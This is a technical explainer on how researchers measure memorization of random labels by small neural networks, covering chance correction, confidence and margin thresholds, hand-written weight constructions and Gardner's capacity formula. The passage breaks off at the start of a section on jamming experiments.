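# Memorization of Random Labels by Small Neural Networks: Definitions, Data and Network Size

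## Random-label experiments and the terms they use

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of examples. A network can match its examples by learning a rule that also works on new ones, which researchers call generalization, or by storing the individual answers, which they call memorization. On ordinary data the two are hard to distinguish, because a correct answer looks the same either way. If an experimenter assigns the answers, or labels, at random, there is no rule to find, so any accuracy above chance must come from memorization.

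### The basic experiment

The experimenter draws N inputs, usually lists of D random numbers from a Gaussian distribution. Each input gets one of V labels, chosen uniformly at random regardless of the input, and the label stays fixed. The network trains on the N pairs repeatedly, and each full pass is called an epoch. After training, the experimenter runs the network on the same N inputs and counts how many labels it predicts correctly.

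In *Memory 1*, a blog post from February 2026, Liu ran about the simplest version of the experiment, using a single linear layer that computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the input numbers. Liu fixed V at 40, tried D from 10 to 40 and raised N in steps from 5 to 400. With D = 10, the layer has 400 weights. *Memory 2*, a follow-up, adds hidden layers between input and output. W is the width of a hidden layer, meaning its number of units, and P is the total number of trainable parameters.

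A network trained on random labels cannot beat chance on new inputs. If a new input and label are drawn by the same procedure, the label is independent of both the input and the training set. The network's output therefore matches the label with probability 1/V, or 2.5% when V is 40, regardless of the network's confidence, design or length of training. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images they grew more confident and disagreed more with one another, while accuracy stayed near chance.

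The same reasoning shows why a good fit to the training set means the network has stored the labels. Before training, the weights have no connection with the labels, so the network gets about N/V of them right, or two or three out of 100 when V is 40. If it gets all 100 right afterwards, the information about the labels must have entered through training, because the inputs and the network's design contained none. Song and Ye (2026) calculate the amount of this information in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* One random label takes log₂V bits to specify, so the trained weights have to hold N·log₂V bits for N labels, or about 532 bits in this example.

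A network need not use a separate slot to store each point. A finite random sample always has accidental regularities, and Liu found that a linear layer given more points than it can fit seems to exploit them. Liu compares this to a fair coin that happens to land heads 52 times in 100, where always answering "heads" gets 52 right. That rule is still information about this particular sample and is useless for the next one, but it takes much less storage than 100 separate outcomes.

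One reason to prefer Gaussian inputs is that real images have more structure in common. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 different starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. When the inputs were noise, the examples differed in difficulty about as much as chance alone would predict. When the inputs were real images with random labels, chance did not explain the differences, which suggests that the network was using patterns shared by several images.

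### Scores, probabilities and losses

A network that classifies inputs into V labels outputs V raw scores, called logits, for each input. The network predicts the label with the highest logit, so if V = 3 and the logits are 2, 1 and 0, it predicts label one.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A course page from Calvin University compares softmax to turning players' skill scores into their chances of winning. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same result.

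Training minimizes a single number called the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If label one is correct in the example, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. If label three is correct, it is 2.41. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the three labels has a loss of ln 3, about 1.10, whichever label is correct. According to lecture notes from Duke University, the loss is zero when the correct label has probability one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

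Squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the logits and their targets, which are typically 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the first label is correct, the logits 2, 1 and 0 miss their targets by 1, 1 and 0, so the loss is 1² + 1² + 0² = 2. Half of that loss comes from the correct label's logit being too high.

Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the prediction unchanged, but cross-entropy falls below 0.0001 and squared error jumps to 461. So the two losses affect training quite differently on a point that is already classified correctly. Neither loss measures how many labels the network reproduces, and training can lower either one without changing any predictions.

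### Where the method comes from

The question of how large a network must be to fit N arbitrary labels goes back to work by Cover and others in the 1960s, according to *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026). The modern random-label experiment comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), which appeared at a conference in 2017. They challenged the conventional view that a model does well on new data because its model family is limited in what it can fit, or because of regularization (techniques that favour simpler solutions). They trained each network on the true labels and then, with identical settings, on a copy of the data with random labels, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane".

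Four of their networks were trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Two were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, and were smaller versions of the Inception and AlexNet designs. The other two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of fully connected layers, with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. For example, the one-layer MLP takes inputs of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so D = 2,352, with W = 512 and V = 10. It has 2,352 × 512 + 512 × 10 weights plus 522 additive constants, so P = 1,209,866.

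| Network | P | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy | True labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

None of these runs used explicit regularization. The four networks trained on random labels all scored within one percentage point of chance (10%) on the test images. When trained on true labels, the same networks scored between 50% and 86%.

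Zhang and colleagues also trained a much larger network, Inception V3, on ImageNet with random labels. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and got 0.11% accuracy on the test images, where chance is 0.1%. The researchers had not retuned the training settings for the random labels, and they thought some tuning might well have let the network fit all of them.

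They then corrupted the CIFAR-10 images. In one version they shuffled the pixels of each image differently, which preserved its overall mix of colours. In another they replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error, and they started to converge sooner on scrambled images than on real images with random labels. The paper suggests this is because random inputs are further apart than photographs from the same category, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit.

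Zhang and colleagues concluded from this that the "effective capacity" of these networks is enough to memorize an entire data set, and that doing so increases training time by only a small constant factor. In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues informally explained effective capacity as the size of the set of models that the learning procedure can reach. Arpit and colleagues formally defined it as the set of all functions that a given model and training procedure can together arrive at on some data set. The training procedure matters in practice, since the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The other three CIFAR-10 networks still fitted the random labels almost completely with weight decay.

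The original paper also gives a short constructive proof that a network with one hidden layer and only 2N + D weights can assign any N values to any N distinct inputs.

1. Pick a direction and project every input onto it, so that each input becomes one number and no two coincide.
2. Give each input its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that input's number. The unit outputs the amount by which a projection exceeds its threshold, or zero.
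3. The input with the lowest number then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. Set the output weights in that order, and each new weight fixes one more input without disturbing the earlier ones.

The shared direction uses D weights, the thresholds use N and the outputs use another N. For CIFAR-10 the total is 102,352, less than a tenth of the size of the smallest network in the table. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training finds weights that fit the random labels.

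Random-label results do not disprove the classical generalization bounds. These bounds use measures such as Rademacher complexity, which is the ability of a family of models to match random plus-or-minus labels. If networks match them perfectly, the measure is at its maximum, and the resulting bound is still true but guarantees nothing useful about new data. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay on how the field's views developed, argues that the classical bounds still hold but are looser than they could be.

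Later research has used the link to Rademacher complexity to study memorization. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that learns true labels while an added output, the "head", learns random ones. The head's accuracy correlated strongly with the whole network's accuracy when trained on random labels alone.

### Random labels and noisy labels

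Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on data with noisy labels, giving each CIFAR-10 image a random label with probability p and keeping its original label otherwise. The networks fitted every such training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with p until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Because the original labels still follow a rule, a correct prediction on a training point does not prove that the network memorized it. Researchers therefore count how many corrupted points the network predicts with their wrong label.

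The effect of label corruption depends on how the new labels are drawn. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, compared several recipes, mainly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. If the new label is drawn uniformly from all ten classes, about one in ten of the selected points keeps its true label by chance, so a nominal corruption rate of 40% means that about 36% of the labels are wrong. Another recipe draws only from the nine incorrect classes. When it is applied to every point, the labels still follow a strong rule, because no digit ever receives its true label. Test accuracy in those runs fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected by chance, and the predictions still carried information about the true class. These labels are therefore not random in the sense that matters here, which is independence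 from the input.

Baygorrea and Gomes also tested for storage in a way that works on noisy data. They measured how much the network's predictions reveal about a point's noisy label once the true class is known. This rose on the training set as the network memorized, but stayed near zero on test images with freshly drawn noisy labels.

### Small networks, four definitions and the open disputes

"Small" here means anything from a single linear layer to a few million parameters, which includes all four CIFAR-10 networks in the table but not Inception V3. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity on random strings of tokens, the units of text that language models read. The transformers (the design behind today's language models) in its main table have about 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*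 (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) used some much smaller transformers, with width 8. One of these with a single layer has 888 parameters outside the table that stores a vector for each token.

Small networks can memorize only modest amounts of data, so an experimenter can find the data set size at which they stop fitting the labels. They also take little compute to train. Attri and Guth trained 240 networks across a range of widths and data set sizes, and the median run took about a minute.

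Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Arpit and colleagues formally defined memorization, and later researchers have filled the gap in four ways:

- Basareh and colleagues, like Liu with the linear layer, count a point as memorized when the correct label has the highest score.
- A stricter rule also requires the network to give that label at least a set probability, or the point to lie some minimum distance from the decision boundary.
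- Morris and colleagues, and Song and Ye after them, measure the bits that the network's probabilities save over uniform guessing.
- Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, take the chance that a network trained with the point predicts its label and subtract the chance for a network trained without it.

The results disagree in several places, only partly because their definitions differ. Liu found that a linear layer's capacity grows in proportion to the input dimension, though the apparent ceiling changes with the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The results conflict more sharply on network size. Morris and colleagues report that capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters, at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues find that the number of facts a transformer can hold grows exponentially with its width, and attribute the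 linear results in earlier work to short training and limited tuning.

Findings on training time also conflict. Arpit and colleagues needed more epochs to memorize a larger data set, while Attri and Guth needed fewer. The choice of loss has had less attention. *More findings on memorization and double descent*, a write-up of toy experiments, notes that cross-entropy and squared error have different inductive biases, meaning they favour different solutions.

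## Counting a point as memorized when its label is predicted

Under the simplest definition, which Liu uses, a training point is memorized if the correct label has the highest logit, by any margin. The label with the highest logit is called the argmax.

This definition is crude, but it needs no cut-off, because a point counts as memorized whenever the network gives its label the highest probability. A rule based on confidence requires the researcher to choose a cut-off, and cut-offs of 50% and 99% can give very different counts for the same network.

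The count also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. This is useful because a network that already classifies every point correctly can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its weights. This raises its confidence without changing the number of correct predictions, so its confidence partly reflects how long it was trained.

The same count works for any loss. A network trained with squared error outputs numbers that need not behave like probabilities, and a network with hand-set weights has no training loss. Both still score one label highest, so a researcher can compare them directly with a network trained on cross-entropy.

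### Correcting for lucky guesses

A network gets some labels right by accident. Suppose it has stored m of the N labels, and its predictions for the other N − m have no connection with the right answers. Each of those predictions is correct with probability 1/V, so on average

correct = m + (N − m)/V.

Solving for m gives

m = (correct − N/V) / (1 − 1/V).

If there are two possible labels and a network predicts 900 of 1,000 correctly, it has stored (900 − 500)/0.5 = 800. The other 100 are correct guesses, half of the 200 labels it has not stored. The correction shrinks as the number of possible labels grows. Liu's linear layer with 40 input dimensions and 40 possible labels levelled off at roughly 160 correct predictions. For N = 400 points, the formula gives (160 − 10)/0.975, or about 154 stored labels.

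These are estimates, since the number of lucky matches varies from run to run. In the two-label example, it typically differs from its average by about 7, and the formula doubles that to an error of about 14 labels. In the 40-label example, the error is two or three labels.

The correction is largest when the training set is much larger than the number of labels the network can store. A network that can store 800 binary labels would get about 5,400 right if it trained on 10,000 points, and the raw count would rise by one for every two points added. With 40 possible labels, it would rise by one for every 40 points. The count for Liu's layer with ten input dimensions kept rising slowly after the layer reached its ceiling of about 40. Liu attributes this to a learning rate that was too low, but chance alone would add about nine correct labels between N = 40 and N = 400.

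The formula assumes that a network is right exactly 1/V of the time on points it has not stored, but in a finite sample a network can do better, for example by always outputting the most common label. If 1,000 binary labels come from coin flips, the more common label appears about 513 times on average. A network that always outputs that label gets about 513 right, and the formula gives a count of about 25 stored labels, although the network has stored only which label is more common. With 40 labels and 400 points, the most common label appears about 17 times instead of 10, and the formula gives a count of about seven.

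An experimenter can remove the advantage of guessing the most common label by giving every label the same number of points. Subtler regularities remain, such as an input coordinate that happens to be higher on average among the points with one label. A network that uses many weak regularities is neither storing labels nor guessing them in the formula's sense. The corrected count is then best read as the number of labels that a network limited to storing and guessing would have to store to reach the same accuracy.

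### Deciding when a whole data set is memorized

To state a capacity, a researcher also needs a rule for when a whole data set counts as memorized. Under the strictest rule the network must predict every label, and under looser ones 99%, 95% or 90% is enough. The four CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues predicted between 99.34% and 100% of their random labels, so all four meet the 99% threshold but only two meet the 100% threshold. Their Inception V3 predicted 95.20% of its random labels on ImageNet, which meets the 95% threshold but not the 99% threshold.

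How much should a looser rule raise capacity? Information theory supplies a ceiling. To specify labels with a fraction ε of them allowed to be wrong takes at least

log₂V − H(ε) − ε·log₂(V − 1)

bits per label, where H(ε) = −ε·log₂ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε). Without errors it takes log₂V bits. The ratio of the two is the most that a looser rule can gain for a network that already uses its storage perfectly. The table gives this ratio, along with the share of labels that the chance correction treats as stored.

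| Labels that must be right | Share stored, V = 2 | Share stored, V = 40 | Largest gain in N, V = 2 | Largest gain in N, V = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | none | none |
| 99% | 98% | 99.0% | 1.09 times | 1.03 times |
| 95% | 90% | 94.9% | 1.40 times | 1.12 times |
| 90% | 80% | 89.7% | 1.88 times | 1.23 times |

With 40 labels, lowering the required accuracy from 100% to 90% should raise capacity by at most about a quarter. A larger increase means that something other than limited capacity kept the network from fitting the last few points, such as a learning rate that was too high or training that stopped too early.

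The general form of these rules dates from 2019. Researchers were studying double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow, and they wanted a measure of how much a network can fit in practice. They called it effective model complexity. Its definition starts from a training procedure, meaning anything that takes a labelled training set and returns a classifier. Draw n points from some distribution, run the procedure on them, and measure the error on those same points. Average that error over many draws. The effective model complexity is the largest n for which the average stays at or below a chosen ε:

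EMC = max { n : average training error on n points ≤ ε }.

Setting ε to 0.1 gives the 90% rule. The survey *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (2021) explains that effective model complexity was meant to depend on the training process and the data as well as the network's design. Training a network for longer can therefore raise its effective model complexity without adding parameters. When the labels are random, the measure is the network's capacity at a stated error tolerance.

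### Trained weights against weights written by hand

In 2026 two researchers used these rules to test how well people understand how networks store facts. The challenge was to set a network's weights without gradient descent, the standard training method of repeatedly adjusting weights to lower the loss, so that the network stores as many facts as a trained one. Formulas and step-by-step assignment were allowed, but general-purpose optimizers were not.

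Each fact was a pair of input tokens with one output label. The code picked N distinct pairs at random from all possible pairs and assigned the labels as evenly as possible, so a network gained nothing by always predicting the most common label. The pairs and labels had no pattern to compress.

The researchers found each capacity by binary search, trying more facts after a success and fewer after a failure. At each step they trained 11 networks on the same facts from different random starting weights, and recorded separately whether any, most (at least six) or all of them succeeded. They ran each search four times. The "any" rule gave the steadiest answers, and they based their main results on it. The "all" rule was the least steady, since one failed run is enough to make it count as a failure.

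If each run succeeds independently with the same probability, a network size has a 50% chance of passing the "any" rule when that probability is 6%, and of passing the "all" rule when it is 94%. The "any" rule therefore gives the size at which a perfect fit is possible but rare, while the "all" rule gives the size at which it is routine. Effective model complexity with ε = 0 is stricter than either rule because it requires every run to succeed on every fresh draw of the data, and these experiments kept the facts fixed.

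#### What training fails to find

The researchers first tested a one-layer transformer with different parts switched on or off, requiring it to predict every label correctly. The multilayer perceptron mattered most. Adding it let a network learn between 60% and 373% more facts, depending on the other parts. The simplest networks without it learned at most 208 facts. Some of these gains are underestimates because the data contained only 1,024 distinct pairs and some networks learned all of them.

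Several results reflected the difficulty of training more than the limits of the network design. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Networks that mixed the two tokens in fixed, equal proportions learned up to 39% more facts than networks that learned their own attention. Learned attention can reproduce the equal mixture, so it must have been harder to train.

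One design did almost as badly as having no perceptron at all. It used normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and had no additive constants and no connection bypassing the perceptron. Another researcher reran it and found that it could fit more facts than it learned in training. In this design, normalization only multiplies each input's logits by a positive number, so it doesn't change which label scores highest. The researcher copied the weights of an unnormalized network that had fitted 672 facts into the normalized one, which then got all 672 right. When trained directly, the normalized network had reached only 504. The test relied on the fact that the argmax rule ignores scale, since a rule based on confidence could have given the two networks different results for identical predictions.

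#### The hand-written construction

For the challenge itself, the researchers reduced the network to one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible first token and one for every possible second token. It adds the weights for the two input tokens and applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A final set of weights turns the units' outputs into logits. The hidden layer has fewer units than there are input tokens, so the network cannot use a separate unit for each fact, which the construction of Zhang and colleagues does.

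Nor is one unit per label enough. Suppose the pairs (a, b) and (c, d) have a certain label and the pairs (a, d) and (c, b) do not. A unit that is silent for the first two pairs and active for the other two would need the same four weights to add up to zero or less and also to more than zero. Each label therefore needs several units, and labels have to share them. The construction works as follows:

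1. Give each label a set of hidden units. The sets overlap, but no two labels have exactly the same one.
2. For each unit, list every fact whose label uses it. Give a weight of −1 to the first tokens that appear most often in the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
3. If a listed fact has no token with a weight of −1, set the weights of both its tokens to 0. Give every remaining token a weight of +1. The two weights of any listed fact now add up to zero or less, so the unit is silent for all of them.
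4. Connect each label to its own units with a weight of −2, and to all other units with a weight of 0.

When the network receives a stored pair, all the units of the correct label are silent and its logit is exactly zero. Any other label with at least one active unit gets a negative logit, so the prediction can go wrong only when all the units of some other label are also silent, which produces a tie. The construction uses silence as the signal because every negative sum becomes exactly zero, whereas active units differ in strength and a few strong ones could make a wrong label win.

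The −2 is arbitrary. With −0.002 in its place every prediction would be the same, although the softmax probabilities would be almost uniform.

#### Results at 90% and 100%

The researchers compared this construction with fully trained networks and with a hybrid that had handwritten input weights and trained output weights. They increased all the network's dimensions together, so the number of parameters grew roughly with the square of the model dimension. An exponent of 2 therefore means the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

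| Weights | Fitted exponent, 90% rule | Fitted exponent, 100% rule | Facts compared with trained networks, 90% rule | Facts compared with trained networks, 100% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1.97 | 2.04 | – | – |
| Hybrid | 2.04 | 2.09 | about 3.5 times fewer | about 3.5 times fewer |
| Hand-written | 1.93 | lower than trained | about 9.7 times fewer | about 27 times fewer at one size, and widening |

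The researchers caution against reading much into small departures from 2, which may be noise in the fit or vanish in larger networks. If so, the choice of rule hardly affects how the capacity of trained networks grows. Doubling the model dimension multiplies the number of facts by 3.9 under one rule and 4.1 under the other.

The rule changes the conclusion about the hand-written weights. At 90%, the construction looks like a less efficient version of what training finds, and its capacity grows at nearly the same rate. At 100%, it falls further behind as the networks get larger, and the researchers suspect a flaw in their algorithm. The gap grows from 9.7-fold to 27-fold, so the stricter rule cut the hand-written capacity by a factor of at least about 2.8. Perfect storage would allow a factor of only 1.23 with 40 labels, so most of the loss has to come from the construction.

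A likely reason is that accidental ties are rare, but the 100% rule allows none. If each fact fails independently, a network with 1,000 facts has an even chance of getting them all right only if the failure rate is below 0.07%. The 90% rule tolerates a failure rate of 10%. Training can repair individual failures because it keeps adjusting the weights for points that are still wrong, which a fixed recipe does not do. The hybrid supports this explanation, since its gap is about 3.5 under both rules. Training the output weights alone is therefore enough to remove the extra gap under the 100% rule.

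The hybrid also did much better than networks with random input weights and trained output weights, so the hand-written input weights help, but they do not closely resemble trained ones. Trained networks appear to mark facts with patterns of active units, and their weights are spread over a range of values instead of being limited to −1, 0 and 1.

Soon after the challenge appeared, AI agents found hand-written solutions that perform about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The gaps in the table therefore apply to one construction, not to hand-written weights in general.

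#### Other constructions and narrow leads

Researchers at Stanford have also built fact-storing networks directly. In Hazy Research's *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), one set of weights is random and another comes from solving a system of linear equations. In the challenge's preliminary trial on the token-pair task, an adaptation of this recipe beat even the challenge's hybrid but still fell well short of training. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) gives a recipe that comes within 6 to 10 times of trained networks when the input vectors are spread evenly in all directions. The number of weights it needs for F facts grows as F·log F.

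With one more hidden unit than there are input tokens, a much simpler construction stores every possible pair without error, so the 90% and 100% rules give the same result. Each first token switches on its own unit, and the second token sets that unit's value to the number of the correct label. The extra unit is always on and helps convert the value into logits. If the value is a, suitable output weights give label k a logit of 2ka − k², which is highest when k = a.

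The network always predicts the correct label, but sometimes by a small margin. If the correct label is number 20, its logit is 400, and the logits of labels 19 and 21 are both 399. With 40 labels, the network's confidence in the correct one is about 56%. Dividing all the output weights by 100 would lower that to less than 6% without changing any predictions.

These weights memorize the data perfectly at either scale by the argmax definition. But they would be fragile inside a transformer, where, as Hazy Research points out, attention passes the perceptron a noisy version of each input. An error of 3% in the active unit's value would change the predicted label from 20 to 21.

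## Requiring a minimum confidence or margin

Under the argmax rule, a label counts as stored even if its probability is only slightly higher than that of any other label. With 40 possible labels, for example, a network can give the correct one a probability of 3% and each of the others just under 2.5%. Sampling from the network's probabilities would then produce the correct label only 3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for an untrained network that gave all labels equal probability.

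One remedy is to count a point as memorized only if the network's confidence in its label reaches a threshold t, such as 0.9. Any threshold above 0.5 is at least as strict as the argmax rule, because no other label can then have a higher probability. An experimenter who sets t below 0.5 also has to require that the label have the highest probability. Otherwise, with t = 0.3, a label with a confidence of 0.4 would count even if another label had 0.6.

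### What the average loss says about confidence

Because cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the confidence, a confidence of at least t is the same thing as a loss of at most −ln t, which is 0.105 for t = 0.9. (Networks trained with squared error need a threshold on their raw outputs instead.)

Experimenters often report only the average loss L over all N points, but L limits how many points can fall below the threshold t. The total loss is N·L, each point below t adds more than −ln t to it, and no point's loss is negative. Fewer than N·L/(−ln t) points can therefore lie below t. With L = 0.01 and t = 0.9, that is fewer than 9.5% of the points.

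| Threshold t | Largest loss a point may have | Most points below t if L = 0.01 | Most points below t if L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 99.5% | 9.9% |

The top row also gives an upper limit on the number of wrong predictions, because a network that predicts the wrong label has a confidence of at most 0.5 in the right one. With 1,000 points, an average loss below 0.00069 guarantees that every prediction is correct.

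The limits are worst cases, and the true number of failing points can be far lower. Suppose 1,000 points have an average loss of 0.01. If every point has the same loss, each has a confidence of 0.99005 and passes a threshold of 0.99. If almost all the points are just under the threshold, 994 of them fail. One point with a confidence of about 1 in 22,000 could also account for the whole loss, with the other 999 fitted perfectly. An experimenter applying a threshold of 0.99 therefore has to record the confidence of each point, because an average loss of 0.01 gives almost no information about how many fail.

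### Why enough training passes any threshold

The weakness of a confidence threshold is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two labels. Let s be the norm of its weight vector, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Let k be a point's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, which is positive if the point lies on the correct side. The correct label's logit then exceeds the other one by s·k, and the softmax function gives

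confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·k)).

Doubling every weight doubles s without moving the boundary or changing any margin, so the confidence rises on every point the classifier gets right. Reaching a confidence threshold t at margin k requires a norm of at least ln(t/(1 − t))/k. With k = 0.5, the minimum norm is about 4.4 for a threshold of 0.9, 9.2 for 0.99 and 13.8 for 0.999.

Once a network classifies every training point correctly, cross-entropy training keeps enlarging the weights. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) point out in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* that the loss reaches zero only if the weights become infinite, so training never settles. Given enough time, the confidence on every point passes any threshold below 1, so requiring a minimum confidence only lengthens training compared with the argmax rule.

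If all the points have the same margin and the direction of the weights no longer changes, plain gradient descent needs about ten times as much training to raise the confidence from 0.9 to 0.99, and another factor of ten to reach 0.999. Two experimenters who both use a threshold of 0.99 could therefore report different capacities for the same network only because one of them stopped training earlier.

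The same holds with more labels. In the example with 40 labels, a confidence of 3% means the correct logit exceeds the others by about 0.19. Multiplying the output weights by 31 raises this difference to 5.9 and the confidence to 90%.

This also limits how well a threshold can exclude fragile storage. Tripling the output weights of the hand-written network that stores every token pair would raise its confidence on label 20 from 56% to 91% but leave it just as sensitive to small errors in its input.

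#### When the threshold does make a difference

A confidence threshold changes the number of points counted as memorized if something, most commonly weight decay, keeps the norm of the weights down. Suppose every point has a margin of 0.5 and training minimizes the average cross-entropy plus λs²/2, where s is the norm and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The norm stops growing when a further increase would add as much to the penalty as it removes from the cross-entropy. The final confidence is about 98% for λ = 0.001, 91% for 0.01 and 69% for 0.1. With λ = 0.01, every point is classified correctly and passes a threshold of 0.9, but none passes 0.99.

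Penalties can also make some predictions wrong, because they change the direction of the weights as well as their size. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed this in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, using data in which some labels follow a rule and the rest are random. With almost no penalty, all the nonlinear kernel models they studied fitted the training labels perfectly. The penalty that gave the best predictions on new points was often larger, and it made the models worse at recalling the random labels. Farné and colleagues counted a random label as recalled if the output had the right sign, so the larger penalty reduced recall even without a threshold.

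A short training run has a similar effect to a penalty, and how much the weight norm grows in a fixed time depends on the size of the data set. *How does memorization affect l2?*, a post on Liu's blog that an AI agent partly wrote, trained a small network on random labels for 1,000 steps. The network had two hidden layers of 100 units, 9 input dimensions and 17 possible labels. Its norm grew more as the number of points rose to about 3,200, and grew less beyond that. The post's explanation is that a small data set takes little movement of the weights to fit, while points in a large one pull the weights in conflicting directions. The peak was near the post's rough estimate of the network's capacity, about 5,000 points, but it comes from a single series of runs, and the norm covers all the weights, whatever their effect on the margins. Even so, the result of applying a confidence threshold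 after a fixed number of steps is likely to depend on both how much the network can store and how far its weights have had time to grow.

### Gardner's formula for a required margin

Multiplying the weights can change a point's confidence but not its distance from the decision boundary, called its margin. An experimenter can require every point to have a margin of at least k, and multiplying the weights will not help meet that requirement.

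Elizabeth Gardner, a British theoretical physicist, worked out in 1988 how many random points a linear classifier can hold under this requirement. Each input consists of D independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and each point gets one of two labels at random. When N and D are both large, the largest possible number of points per input dimension is

N/D = 1 / [(1 + k²)·Φ(k) + k·φ(k)],

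where φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k and Φ(k) is the area under it to the left of k. At k = 0 this gives 2, the known limit for linear classifiers without a margin. It falls to 0.96 at k = 0.5, 0.52 at k = 1 and 0.20 at k = 2. For a sense of scale, about two thirds of random points lie within a distance of 1 of an arbitrary boundary, so k = 1 is a demanding requirement.

Clark and Sompolinsky (2024) give a short derivation in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*. It runs roughly as follows:

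1. Think of each point's margin before the classifier makes any adjustment for that point. It depends only on the weights fitted to the other points, so it is a random number z from the bell curve.
2. If z is already at least k, the point needs no adjustment. Otherwise the weights have to make up the shortfall, k − z.
3. The cost of an adjustment is the square of the shortfall. The average cost per point, multiplied by the number of points per dimension, cannot exceed 1.

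At k = 0, half of the points have no shortfall and the other half have an average squared shortfall of 1. The average squared shortfall over all points is therefore one half, and two points fit per dimension. For other values of k, calculating the average gives Gardner's expression. The derivation treats the adjustments as independent of the data, which is false, but Clark and Sompolinsky show with a more careful calculation that the result is still correct because of a symmetry in the problem.

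Gardner's calculation used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Mézard (1989) reached the same result without it in *The space of interactions in neural networks*. Mathematicians later confirmed the formula. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) includes a theorem that, for any margin of zero or more, almost certainly no weights achieve the margin when there are more points than the formula allows.

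The physicists required a margin because of the same fragility that affects the hand-written network. They were studying memories in which a network has to recover a stored pattern from a damaged version. Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, proposed training rules that make the smallest margin as large as possible, so that the network can recover patterns from more heavily damaged versions. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) explains that with a large enough margin the output stays correct even if some of the input bits are wrong. For example, if a classifier has 100 inputs of plus or minus one and weights of equal size, flipping one input changes the point's distance from the boundary by 0.2. With a margin of 0.5, the output therefore stays correct after any two flips.

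#### Capacity at a confidence threshold

Gardner's formula also shows how much a confidence threshold reduces capacity when the weight norm is limited. If the norm can be at most s, a confidence of t requires a margin of ln(t/(1 − t))/s, and the formula gives the capacity at that margin. The table lists this capacity, the largest number of points per input dimension, for a linear classifier with two labels.

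| Largest weight norm | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | t = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.19 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces capacity by 30% when the weight norm is limited to 20 and by 71% when it is limited to 5. Without a limit, it doesn't reduce capacity. A capacity "at 99% confidence" therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports how the size of the weights was limited. The capacities given here are the highest that any weights could achieve under each condition, and a trained classifier may fall short of them.

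### The jamming experiments

For networks with hidden layers, the best-known random-label experiments that require a minimum confidence or margin come from physicists who compared training with jamming. Jamming occurs when grains are packed too densely to avoid contact, and the loose pile turns solid. In this comparison, each training point is a condition to satisfy, and each parameter is a quantity that training can adjust to satisfy those conditions.

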